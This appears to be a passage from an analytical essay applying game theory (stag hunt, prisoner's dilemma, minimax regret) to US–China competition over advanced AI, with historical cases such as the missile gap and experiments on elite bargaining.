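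Changing payoffs don't require a dynamic model either, if the changes are too small to affect the decision. With c at 60, the game is a stag hunt whether g is 4 or 24, though the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint rises from 7% to 40%. A country that is 70% confident would restrain throughout that range. With c at 5, the game is a stag hunt when g is 4 but a prisoner's dilemma when g is 24. Before building a dynamic model, an analyst can fill in one table for the day an agreement would start and another for the day it would end. If restraint is the better choice in both tables, the analyst still has to ask whether the countries could detect cheating in between.

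## Checking what each side believes about the other

An analyst can have the right payoff table for every stage of an agreement and still forecast the wrong outcome, because governments act on what they believe the payoffs are. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries have the same information, and therefore the same view of the benefits of coming first and the dangers of hurrying. Real governments can both think that hurrying is dangerous without knowing that the other thinks so too.

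### A race between two countries that would both rather not

Suppose Washington and Beijing each estimate the shared cost c at 20, which makes the game a stag hunt, but each thinks the other estimates it at 5. The table shows the payoffs either government sees for itself and those it imagines for its rival.

| Outcome for a country | Own payoff (c = 20) | Payoff it imagines for its rival (c = 5) |
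|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 62 | 77 |
| It restrains alone | 38 | 53 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 65 |

In the right-hand column, accelerating gives Beijing 77 rather than 70 if Washington restrains, and 65 rather than 53 if Washington accelerates, so Washington concludes that Beijing will accelerate either way. Washington would then get 38 by restraining and 50 by accelerating, so it accelerates. Beijing reasons the same way about Washington, and both end up with 50, although both would have kept an agreement worth 70 to each.

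Each government then sees what it predicted and takes this as proof that it was right about the other. But a frightened rival would have raced too, not only an ambitious one. What Washington should learn from the race depends on how much it thinks Beijing fears the United States. Suppose Washington initially thought there was a 60% chance that Beijing puts the cost at 5.

| Chance that Beijing would race out of fear if it put the cost at 20 | Washington's belief, after seeing a race, that Beijing puts the cost at 5 |
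|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% |

If American officials assume that nobody could be afraid of them, they will take China's decision to race as proof that its motives are aggressive, but if they accept that even a cautious China would have raced, they learn nothing about its motives from that decision.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of doubt in such cases. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, such as whether Beijing puts the cost at 5 or 20. Misperception is imperfect observation of the adversary's actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has observed, or how much it trusts you.

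Misunderstanding can cause a race even when there is little mistrust. Suppose Washington is 90% sure that Beijing sees the larger danger, but thinks that even if it does, there is only a 60% chance that it trusts America enough to hold back. Then q is 0.54, below the 0.60 Washington needs. Misperception can also end an agreement that both countries are keeping. If both have promised to race forever after a single breach, and each has a 5% chance per round of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, the chance of getting through ten rounds without a false alarm is only 36%.

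Each side can also misread the other's words. When China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said at an international security conference that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, Americans took this as an escalation. The Chinese side says he was restating existing policy.

### Firmness or reassurance

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how rivals come into conflict. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and presses forward when it thinks others are weak. The remedy is to show strength, because concessions invite further demands. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each sees the other's precautions as preparations for aggression. The remedy is reassurance, because threats confirm the other side's fears. People who favour the deterrence model tend to cite the appeasement of Hitler,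 and those who favour the spiral model cite the summer of 1914.

Choosing between the remedies means weighing the risk of restraining alone against the risk of accelerating when Beijing would have restrained. Suppose Washington moves first and Beijing can see what it does. If Washington restrains and Beijing puts the cost at 20, Beijing will restrain too, because it prefers 70 to 62, and Washington will get 70. If Beijing instead puts the cost at 5, it will accelerate and leave Washington with 38. If Washington accelerates, Beijing will accelerate either way, and Washington will get 50. Restraint is therefore the better bet if Washington thinks there is at least a 37.5% chance that Beijing puts the cost at 20.

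In the static table, Washington needed 60% confidence because its choice had no effect on Beijing's, so it could hope to accelerate alone and get 62. Once Beijing can respond, Washington can no longer hope to do so, and reassurance becomes a better bet. The calculation assumes that Beijing could verify the restraint and that Washington couldn't reverse course after learning it had guessed wrong. The second assumption makes restraint look riskier than it would be if Washington could quickly catch up.

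Jervis put much of the blame for spirals on psychology. He thought leaders tend to assume that their peaceful intentions are obvious, so they read a rival's hostile reaction as a sign of ambition. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that suspicion can grow without any bias. In his model of an arms race, each state is uncertain about the other's aims and about what the other believes about its own aims. If aggressive states are more likely to build up arms, a state can rationally treat a build-up as evidence of aggressive aims. States that only want security can sometimes refrain from building to show that they are harmless, especially if they are weak or would lose a great deal in an arms race and a war.

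Such a signal works only if an ambitious state is unwilling to copy it. In the RAND numbers, a country that puts the cost at 5 would gain 12 by tricking its rival into restraint, getting 77 instead of 65. A country that puts the cost at 20 would gain 20 from mutual restraint, getting 70 instead of 50. A concession that reduced a country's payoff by more than 12 but less than 20 would therefore distinguish them, provided that the reduction was the same for both kinds of country and the concession fully convinced the rival. These limits are g and the larger value of c. Kydd similarly argues that a concession needs to carry moderate risk, because an aggressor would happily make one with no military value.

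A signal is hard to believe when the sender gives up little to send it. For example, while Britain and Germany were competing to build battleships, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany told a British newspaper that the German navy was meant for use against Japan. The interview made relations worse. A government that announces its concern for AI safety but changes nothing else is also asking to be trusted on its word alone.

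Some strategists doubt that spirals explain much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, held a symposium on its study disputing the idea that American weapons programmes drive rivals' build-ups. If rivals build for reasons of their own, American restraint won't slow them down. That claim is about the 37.5% threshold for a particular rival at a particular time, so it may hold for one government but not its successor.

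### What American senators said they wanted

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) questioned whether the nuclear arms race had ever been a prisoner's dilemma. He drew on public declarations from both countries and survey data from the US Senate and people standing in for Soviet political elites, and concluded that a "perceptual dilemma" described the race better. In a perceptual dilemma, both countries most want mutual disarmament, but each believes the other most wants to be the only one armed. The two sides therefore have different payoff tables in mind, and neither table matches the true payoffs.

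The evidence has obvious weaknesses. Senators speaking to a researcher and Soviet diplomats speaking in public had good reason to say they preferred mutual disarmament, whether or not they did. People standing in for Soviet leaders could report only what they thought those leaders wanted. Other researchers surveyed Australian members of parliament, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners, and more respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma. But that survey shows how the rivalry looked to bystanders, who can share the same misperceptions.

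In a follow-up experiment, Plous (1987) gave some subjects a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. When the other side continued as before, subjects in both games stayed competitive in what they did, thought and felt. Disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma. This result fits the spiral model's advice and is a practical reason to find out which situation two governments are in, though experimental subjects may not behave as governments do.

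### The missile gap

A government can be wrong about a rival's weapons even when hundreds of professionals work on the estimates. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the country could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers ready. The true number was about four, fewer than the United States had.

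People on both sides gained from the error. The US Air Force produced the highest estimates and wanted money for more missiles and bombers. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the American alarm made his country look stronger than it was.

Analysts had real difficulty judging whether there was a missile gap. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so finding no missiles didn't prove that there were none. Many analysts also estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and others then treated those estimates as predictions of how many they would build. *The Nuclear Seduction*, a polemical book about the arms race, calls the gap faked, which may be fair to some of the people who exploited it.

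Analysts corrected the error by counting launchers in photographs from spy satellites, which began to return film in August 1960, so they didn't have to judge Khrushchev's sincerity. The correction came too late to change much. The new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the Kennedy administration still built a thousand Minuteman missiles. To Soviet leaders, that would have looked like strong evidence for the deterrence model.

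Even an accurate count of weapons would not have settled the most important payoff. *The Nuclear Seduction* argues that a nuclear war would probably have devastated both societies whatever the balance of weapons, and that leaders on both sides seem to have understood this. If so, the size of the gap mattered less to the choice than those debating it suggested.

### Whether Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat

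An official can inflate the threat from Chinese AI by overstating what China can do, what it wants, or what it would gain from winning. In the RAND example, these mistakes amount to setting x too low, China's estimate of c too low, and A − B too high, respectively. Evidence about one of these quantities doesn't settle the other two.

Arbel and Tokson mostly dispute the gain. They argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. OpenAI had revealed little about its methods, but it had shown competitors that the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute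 to factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. Since the best AI also needs chips and power stations, their argument is stronger for algorithms than for the whole industry.

They also argue that talk of a race may bring one about, because each government takes the other's investment as a sign of aggression. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already warned that such rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Arguing that talk can cause a race is different from saying that the race is fictional. Once both countries have accelerated, China is in fact racing, but it may still be false that China would have raced whatever the United States did.

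In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that Washington is chasing AGI while Chinese companies spread "good enough" AI through the economy. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, and China's spending on AI infrastructure is a fraction of America's. He adds that Beijing regulates its AI industry heavily and has slowed its own laboratories by restricting their purchases of Nvidia chips. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 also emphasizes adoption, with targets of 70% AI use among people and businesses by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

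This is good evidence about current Chinese priorities but weaker evidence about preferences. A company that can't get enough advanced chips has to compete on price and wide use, even if it would rather build the most powerful model. Analysts would learn more about those preferences from what Chinese companies did after getting plenty of chips.

Graylin also thinks the commercial rivalry is a stag hunt in which America is hunting the stag alone. But the stag in his account is permanent dominance, which two countries can't share. If Washington wanted dominance most, it would rank leading alone above mutual restraint, and the game would not be a stag hunt.

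Some people profit from the story of an AI race with China. Graylin points to AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group who called a ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". Graylin has interests of his own, having spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to check claims against independent evidence. The Air Force had a motive to exaggerate in 1958, for example, and photographs showed that its estimates were wrong.

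### Superintelligence plans and copied models

The threat Americans see in Chinese AI has some basis, since leaders of Chinese companies have also said they are pursuing the most powerful systems. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's annual conference that AGI was just a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named AGI as his company's goal.

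Chief executives' statements do less to show what Beijing wants. Chinese and American executives alike make them partly to attract investors and engineers. Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as fierce competitors of one another rather than parts of a state plan. But he concedes that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, so an official in Washington can't safely treat the laboratories' ambitions as purely commercial.

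The dispute over distillation shows how two governments can draw opposite conclusions from the same conduct. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using distillation to copy American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had earlier documented campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Arbel and Tokson report that the campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

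Many in Washington see this as theft and as evidence that China will break rules to win. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. Graylin says that most or all laboratories distil one another's models. He also argues that American companies can detect it more easily because their models run on their own servers, whereas anyone can download a Chinese model and run it unobserved. If he is right, the public record will show more Chinese than American copying even if both are common. But the difference in detection doesn't explain the fraudulent accounts, which suggest that the people running them knew they were breaking the rules.

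The evidence for these accusations also varies. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that OpenAI disclosed no evidence when it first accused DeepSeek. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

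Even if the official is right, the accusation supports only part of the case for racing. It suggests that Chinese companies badly want to catch up, but also that they depend on American models and would struggle to pull ahead alone. It doesn't show whether they want to dominate or fear being dominated.

R1 set off a similar disagreement about capability. President Trump called the model a "wake-up call", and Amodei cited it as a reason for tighter chip controls. Goldstein and Salib argue that a closer race should make both countries more willing to call it off. The RAND numbers can illustrate this. Suppose c is 20 and a joint project would give each country 70. If the United States thought it had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 74 from racing and would race. If R1 lowered that estimate to 70%, the expected payoff from racing would fall to 62, and the United States should prefer the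 joint project. Racing is the better choice only if its chance of winning is above about 83%. But the joint project is an option only if Washington believes Beijing would take part. If it doesn't, the news that China is close becomes a reason to hurry, as Goldstein and Salib accept for a race that nobody can cancel.

### Auditing the beliefs in a model

To check for a mismatch, an analyst needs four sets of payoffs: each government's own payoffs as it sees them, and each government's picture of its rival's. *Perceived Images*, a Cold War study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), put online in 2023, is a useful model. Its survey of American writing on the Soviet Union covered Soviet aims, capabilities, strategy and arms control policy. It also gave a separate section to the subject that is easiest to leave out, what Americans assumed about the Soviet view of the United States.

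Each entry should have a source, with a note of who said or did it, for which audience, and what they risked or gave up by doing so. Different sources can imply different games for the same country. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. If the catastrophe would reduce the payoff by 133 points, as the earlier example implies, a 10% risk makes c about 13, just enough for a stag hunt. But the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Chinese analyst who took his words as American policy would enter a much lower c and expect the United States to race.

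Americans face the same choice of sources on China. President Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but a speech requires little sacrifice. A Chinese rule that delayed a valuable product for safety reasons, and was not written for a foreign audience, would be better evidence that the Chinese government thinks c is high.

The analyst should then look for evidence that a frightened rival and an ambitious one would produce at different rates.

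| What to look for | More likely if the rival is afraid | More likely if the rival wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a verified American slowdown | It slows down too | It keeps going or speeds up |
| Response to an offer of mutual inspections | It bargains over the details | It refuses, or leaves its best laboratories out |
| Response to more chips | It keeps its safety limits | It drops them to gain speed |

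Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be motivated by fear or by ambition, and expects a frightened Beijing to accept inspections 60% of the time and an ambitious one 10% of the time. If Beijing accepts, Washington should raise the probability of fear from 50% to 86%. If Beijing refuses, the probability falls only to 31%, because a frightened government may also refuse if it suspects the inspectors of spying. Washington could then offer inspections that reveal less, such as checks on how much power a data centre uses, and see whether Beijing still refuses. It should also estimate how Beijing would read the offer, since a government that expects a trick may mistake a sincere offer for an attempt to find out how far behind it is.

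## Choosing when it is unclear which game is being played

An analyst can know what each government believes about the other and still be unsure which game the governments are playing. In 2026, four analyses of the rivalry between the United States and China reached four different answers. In one, the two countries sabotage each other. Another describes a stag hunt, and a third finds restraint rational for both. In the fourth, the answer depends on the size of the danger, the prize and the leader's head start.

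### Four answers about one rivalry

Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This result requires sabotage to be an available move, which it isn't in the RAND table. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. In the RAND example with c = 5, by contrast, repetition could make restraint possible. Root sees conditions for cooperation after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

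Babic and Wong conclude that the game is a stag hunt from the kind of good AI is. The owner of a model can keep others from using it, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but one person's use doesn't stop another's. They report that some economists call a situation with such goods a stag hunt. But the type of good doesn't determine how governments rank the outcomes. If both countries can use the same models, a country loses little by coming second, so g is small. If the leader can lock its rival out, B falls and g rises. With A at 100, x at 0.3 and c at 5, the RAND example is a stag hunt when B is 80 and a prisoner's dilemma when B is 40. Babic and Wong's conclusion therefore holds only if access stays fairly open or the gains from working together are large. They expect those gains to come from trade and from avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating the other side's threat.

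*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. That could be true in a stag hunt or in harmony, a game where restraint is rational whatever the other state does. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), argues that limits on AI development can be verified and independently audited. States in harmony would have little need for audits, so the proposal fits a stag hunt better.

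Roussel and colleagues don't choose one game. They calculate which values of their inputs lead to which outcome.

### What moves a case from one world to another

In the model, each of two states either races to superintelligence or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and C can be larger than 1. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if the winner raced and never if it paused.

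The odds of winning depend on the leader's head start, Δ, and on σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% if there is no head start. The two states' chances always add up to 1 in the formula, so one of them always builds superintelligence. In practice, σ therefore measures luck, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When σ is large, a head start or a burst of speed makes less difference.

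Suppose the states are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 from a joint pause, so it prefers to race if C is below 1.59. If its rival races, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning and preventing the danger, so it prefers to pause if C is above 8.86. Between these two values, each state does whatever it expects the other to do.

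For a state that would win with probability P if both made the same choice, and with k standing for 0.15/σ, the general rules are:

- Pause if the rival pauses and C > W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−k))/0.15 − 1.
- Pause even if the rival races and C > 0.85W(1 − P)(e^k − 1)/0.15 − 1.

The table applies these rules to five cases and gives the values of C that lead to each outcome. Inputs not mentioned in a row have the same values as in the first row.

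| Inputs | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| Smaller prize, W = 0.7 | Below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Never | Above 5.91 |
| More luck, σ = 0.2 | Below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Never | Above 2.16 |
| Small lead, Δ = 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
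| Larger lead, Δ = 0.2 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. Trust is a stag hunt, and Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma. In Subversion, the leader is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the follower takes the risk because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

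Suppose both governments set C at 2, meaning that the gap between losing and a catastrophe is twice the gap between winning and losing. They are in a stag hunt if neither is ahead, in a race if one has a small lead, and in Subversion if the lead is larger. Two analysts who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about which game is being played because they disagree about who is ahead and by how much.

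The 15% figure affects both the danger and the speed, because a state that takes more risk also moves faster. If it were 30%, the thresholds in the first row would be 0.58 and 21.3. A joint pause would be stable at lower values of C, but a race would also remain stable at much higher values.

Nobody has measured C as governments perceive it. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, where several of the paper's authors work, infers from investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. It also argues that the perceived cost has risen since 2023, citing expert statements, polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence supports a rise in perceived cost but doesn't show how close any government is to a threshold.

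### Doubt about a number and doubt about the moves

An analyst who is unsure of c in the RAND example can average its possible values. If there is a 20% chance that c is 100 and an 80% chance that it is 5, the average is 20 + 4 = 24. With g at 12, a government should restrain if q is above 0.5. A government that is 60% confident in its rival should restrain, even though there is an 80% chance that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it considered only the most likely game, it would accelerate.

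This shortcut works only if the rival's choice is unrelated to c. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to restrain if c is 100, because it sees the same evidence of danger, but only 40% likely if c is 5. Its overall chance of restraining is still 50%, which would leave the government indifferent under the simple average. But because the rival is most likely to cooperate when cooperation matters most, the average of q times c is 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 5 = 19.6. This is well above 12, so the government should restrain.

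Payoffs can't be averaged in this way when it is unclear whether sabotage is possible, because the table that includes sabotage has extra rows and columns with no matching payoffs in the smaller table. An analyst could build a larger game in which chance determines whether sabotage works, but would first have to specify what an attack achieves and what each country knows about it. The analyst may also have no good basis for choosing the probability. *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (2025) examines games with an unknown state about which no player has credible information, and argues that they can't be treated simply as Bayesian games, the standard model in which players assign probabilities to what they don't know.

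It is also unclear what sabotage would do to the game. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think sabotage is relatively easy and would deter states from trying to dominate through AI, because rivals would sabotage any such attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Root's model, by contrast, both countries carry out sabotage.

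A small extension of the RAND example shows how this difference can arise. Suppose an attack on a rival's data centres raises the attacker's chance of building AGI first from 50% to 90%. If A − B is 60, this adds 24 to the attacker's expected payoff. Suppose the risk of war from the attack also lowers each country's expected payoff by 15. The attacker still gains 9, so a threat to attack a racing rival is believable. But the attacker would also gain 9 by attacking a rival that was holding back, so the threat gives the rival no reason to hold back.

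Sabotage can support restraint only if a country would gain from attacking a rival that is racing but not one that is showing restraint, perhaps because an unprovoked attack would bring heavier retaliation. Each government would then have to recognise when its rival had started racing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this would be so difficult that it could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

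Governments may not consider attacking a rival's AI project at all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not be enough, and that bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over apparently harmless work. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A government that would normally rule out sabotage might therefore consider it in a crisis.

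### One policy in three games

When analysts can't tell which game is being played, they can list the plausible ones and look for a policy that does reasonably well in all of them. They are less likely to leave something out if they build the list from questions rather than from the names of famous games. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kritik Bakis's republication of a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Sullivan and Feldman, describes eight possible worlds based on three questions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the lead.

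Sullivan and Feldman think a mutual restraint agreement would be plausible but fragile if superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. If copying were easy, they think the shared danger of AI spreading to terrorists and rogue states could make a deal more viable. If copying were hard and China wasn't racing, the United States could more comfortably slow down alone. Observatorio Global UDLAP summarises their closing advice as choosing the most likely case, then testing policies against more dangerous ones.

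The same procedure works with numbers. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that doesn't depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Suppose, in a simplified version, that both countries agree to restrain themselves and inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheat in time for the other country to match it. The inspections lower each country's payoff by 2 points.

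In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 5, a country that cheats gets 65 if inspectors catch it and 77 if they don't, for an expected payoff of 67.4. A country that keeps the pact gets 70, so the pact can hold. Inspections reduce each country's payoff to 68, compared with 65 in a race.

In the stag hunt with c = 20, each country again gets 68 under the pact, compared with 50 in a race. A country that cheats gets 52.4 on average, so the pact can hold here too. If the countries trusted each other, they could rely on a promise and save the 2 points.

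In the third game, c is still 20, but either country can attack as described above. Each gains 9 by attacking, whether or not the other does, so both attack. Their odds stay equal, but each country loses 15 for each attack. The pact is then worth only 38.

The two countries could avoid this by agreeing to protect their data centres better. Suppose backups and stronger cyberdefences reduce each country's payoff by another 2 points and halve how much an attack changes the odds. An attacker would then gain 12 points but still lose 15, so neither country would attack.

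The table gives the American payoff from each policy, assuming that the countries reach the better equilibrium when there are two. The last column gives the largest gap in any one game between that policy's payoff and the best policy's payoff.

| Policy | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt with sabotage | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 65 | 50 | 20 | 46 |
| Restrain without inspections | 53 | 70 | 40 | 26 |
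| Pact with inspections | 68 | 68 | 38 | 28 |
| Pact with inspections and protected data centres | 66 | 66 | 66 | 4 |

The protected pact is the best policy in only one game, but it is close to the best in the others. Choosing the policy whose worst-case shortfall is smallest is known as minimax regret. This method requires no probabilities, which is useful when nobody can defend one, but it can give too much weight to a far-fetched game. An analyst can check for this by asking how likely sabotage must be to justify the extra protection. Here, the chance of being in the third game must be above about 7%. Officials may be able to agree on whether it is above that threshold even if they can't agree on a precise figure.

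*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient so that the United States can avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down, so it includes the protection but not the pact. If the game turned out to be deadlock, China would refuse the pact, but the United States could still protect its own data centres.

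*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI governance, a method that extends this kind of test to hundreds of possible futures. But testing many futures doesn't help if they differ only in their numbers and all leave out the same move. For example, trying thousands of values for c in the RAND table would not reveal any reason to protect a data centre.

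### Which facts would separate the games

Information is worth gathering if it could change the policy. If sabotage is impossible, learning whether c is 5 or 20 is worth at most 2 points, because the pact with inspections works in both games. But a government that was about to sign the pact without protecting its data centres would gain 28 points by learning that its rival would gain from sabotage. With these numbers, knowing whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt matters less than knowing how long a cyberattack could delay a rival's programme. Each government could start by simulating attacks on its own data centres and measuring how long they take to recover.

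Evidence about the size of the prize also matters. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives one reason to expect a large prize: a company that automated AI research could turn a small lead into overwhelming military superiority. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that lasting dominance requires a breakthrough that others can't copy, and that China has followed American advances too quickly for that.

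If these doubts are justified and A − B is only 30, an attack that raises the odds from 50% to 90% is worth 12 instead of 24. That is less than its cost of 15, so neither country would attack. Signs that AI research was rapidly speeding itself up would weaken these doubts, and Rendall and colleagues think that is also when an attack would be most likely.

### Who chooses the game

Deciding which games to list already involves political choices. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a Cambridge essay collection whose contributors warn that talk of a race can narrow political choices, whether or not it is accurate. According to Bennett School (2026), which published the collection, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the Paris AI summit, reject the idea of a race altogether and want policy to focus on real-world outcomes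 and public benefit. Adding more games to the table above wouldn't address their objection, since every payoff in it depends on which country builds AGI first.

Defenders of modelling can answer that people choose a game even when they don't write one down. A politician who says America can't slow down because China won't has already ranked the outcomes. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven argues that the usual prisoner's dilemma argument relies on an unstated assumption that the harm from losing control of superintelligence would be smaller than the expected benefit of supremacy. Once someone states that assumption, others can ask whether it is true.

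The paper by Roussel and colleagues is a good test of this answer. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A sceptic who suspects that they built the model to make a pause look reasonable can set C to 1 in their formulas and find that two equal states race.

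Openness helps less when someone objects to what the model leaves out, because readers can change C but can't choose an option the model omits. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a third choice, continuing development with more attention to safety, might be best under some conditions. Analysts can reduce this problem by letting opponents add moves and games before anyone calculates a result. In the example above, protecting data centres became worth considering only because the list included a game with sabotage.

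## Testing the assumed behaviour against experiments

Every table so far assumes that governments choose whichever option gives them the higher payoff, and adding games and moves doesn't change that. Experimenters can test this assumption with people, real money and known payoffs. Most have used students or members of the public, though a few have recruited policy elites, meaning people who make or directly shape government or corporate policy.

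### Turning down a profitable deal

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the first player should offer almost nothing. In practice, according to *Know your neighbor*, people usually offer between 25% and 50% of the sum, and those offered less than 20% typically reject it.

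LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, in *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, found that American policy and business elites played less selfishly than the usual experimental subjects, such as students. The elites rejected low offers more often and made higher offers.

The higher offers don't prove that elites are generous. Suppose a player has $100 to split and expects the other to reject $20 half the time but always accept $40. Offering $20 leaves the first player with $40 on average, while offering $40 leaves $60, so even a selfish player would make the higher offer. The rejections are harder to explain, because the player who rejects an offer gives up money. Habit may be part of the reason. *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* notes that elites tend to think like people who will deal with each other again, and such people benefit from a reputation for refusing bad offers.

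A model that predicts a deal because both sides gain from it can be wrong if one side resents getting less. In the RAND example with c = 20, a race gives each country 50. Suppose an agreement would give the United States 66 and China 54. Both gain, so the model predicts that both will sign. But if Chinese officials count each point of the 12-point gap as a loss of half a point, the agreement is worth only 48 to them and they refuse. They would accept if they counted each point of the gap as a loss of less than a third of a point. Nobody has measured that weight for Chinese officials, so an analyst should prefer proposals that split the gains evenly enough that the weight doesn't matter.

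### Patience and foresight

In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues compared 92 American elites with 509 students at the University of California San Diego. The elites had an average of 21 years of relevant experience and included former members of Congress, trade negotiators, civil servants and company executives.

To measure patience, the researchers offered each person 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. To measure strategic reasoning, they used a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others also guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to the equilibrium of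 0. The stakes were low, since a lottery paid $100 to only a few participants.

Most students guessed as if at random or reasoned one step ahead. The elites were more patient and reasoned further ahead, though the two groups overlapped a lot. A low score doesn't always mean poor reasoning, because a player who can reason further but expects everyone else to guess at random should pick 33, just like a player who reasons only one step ahead.

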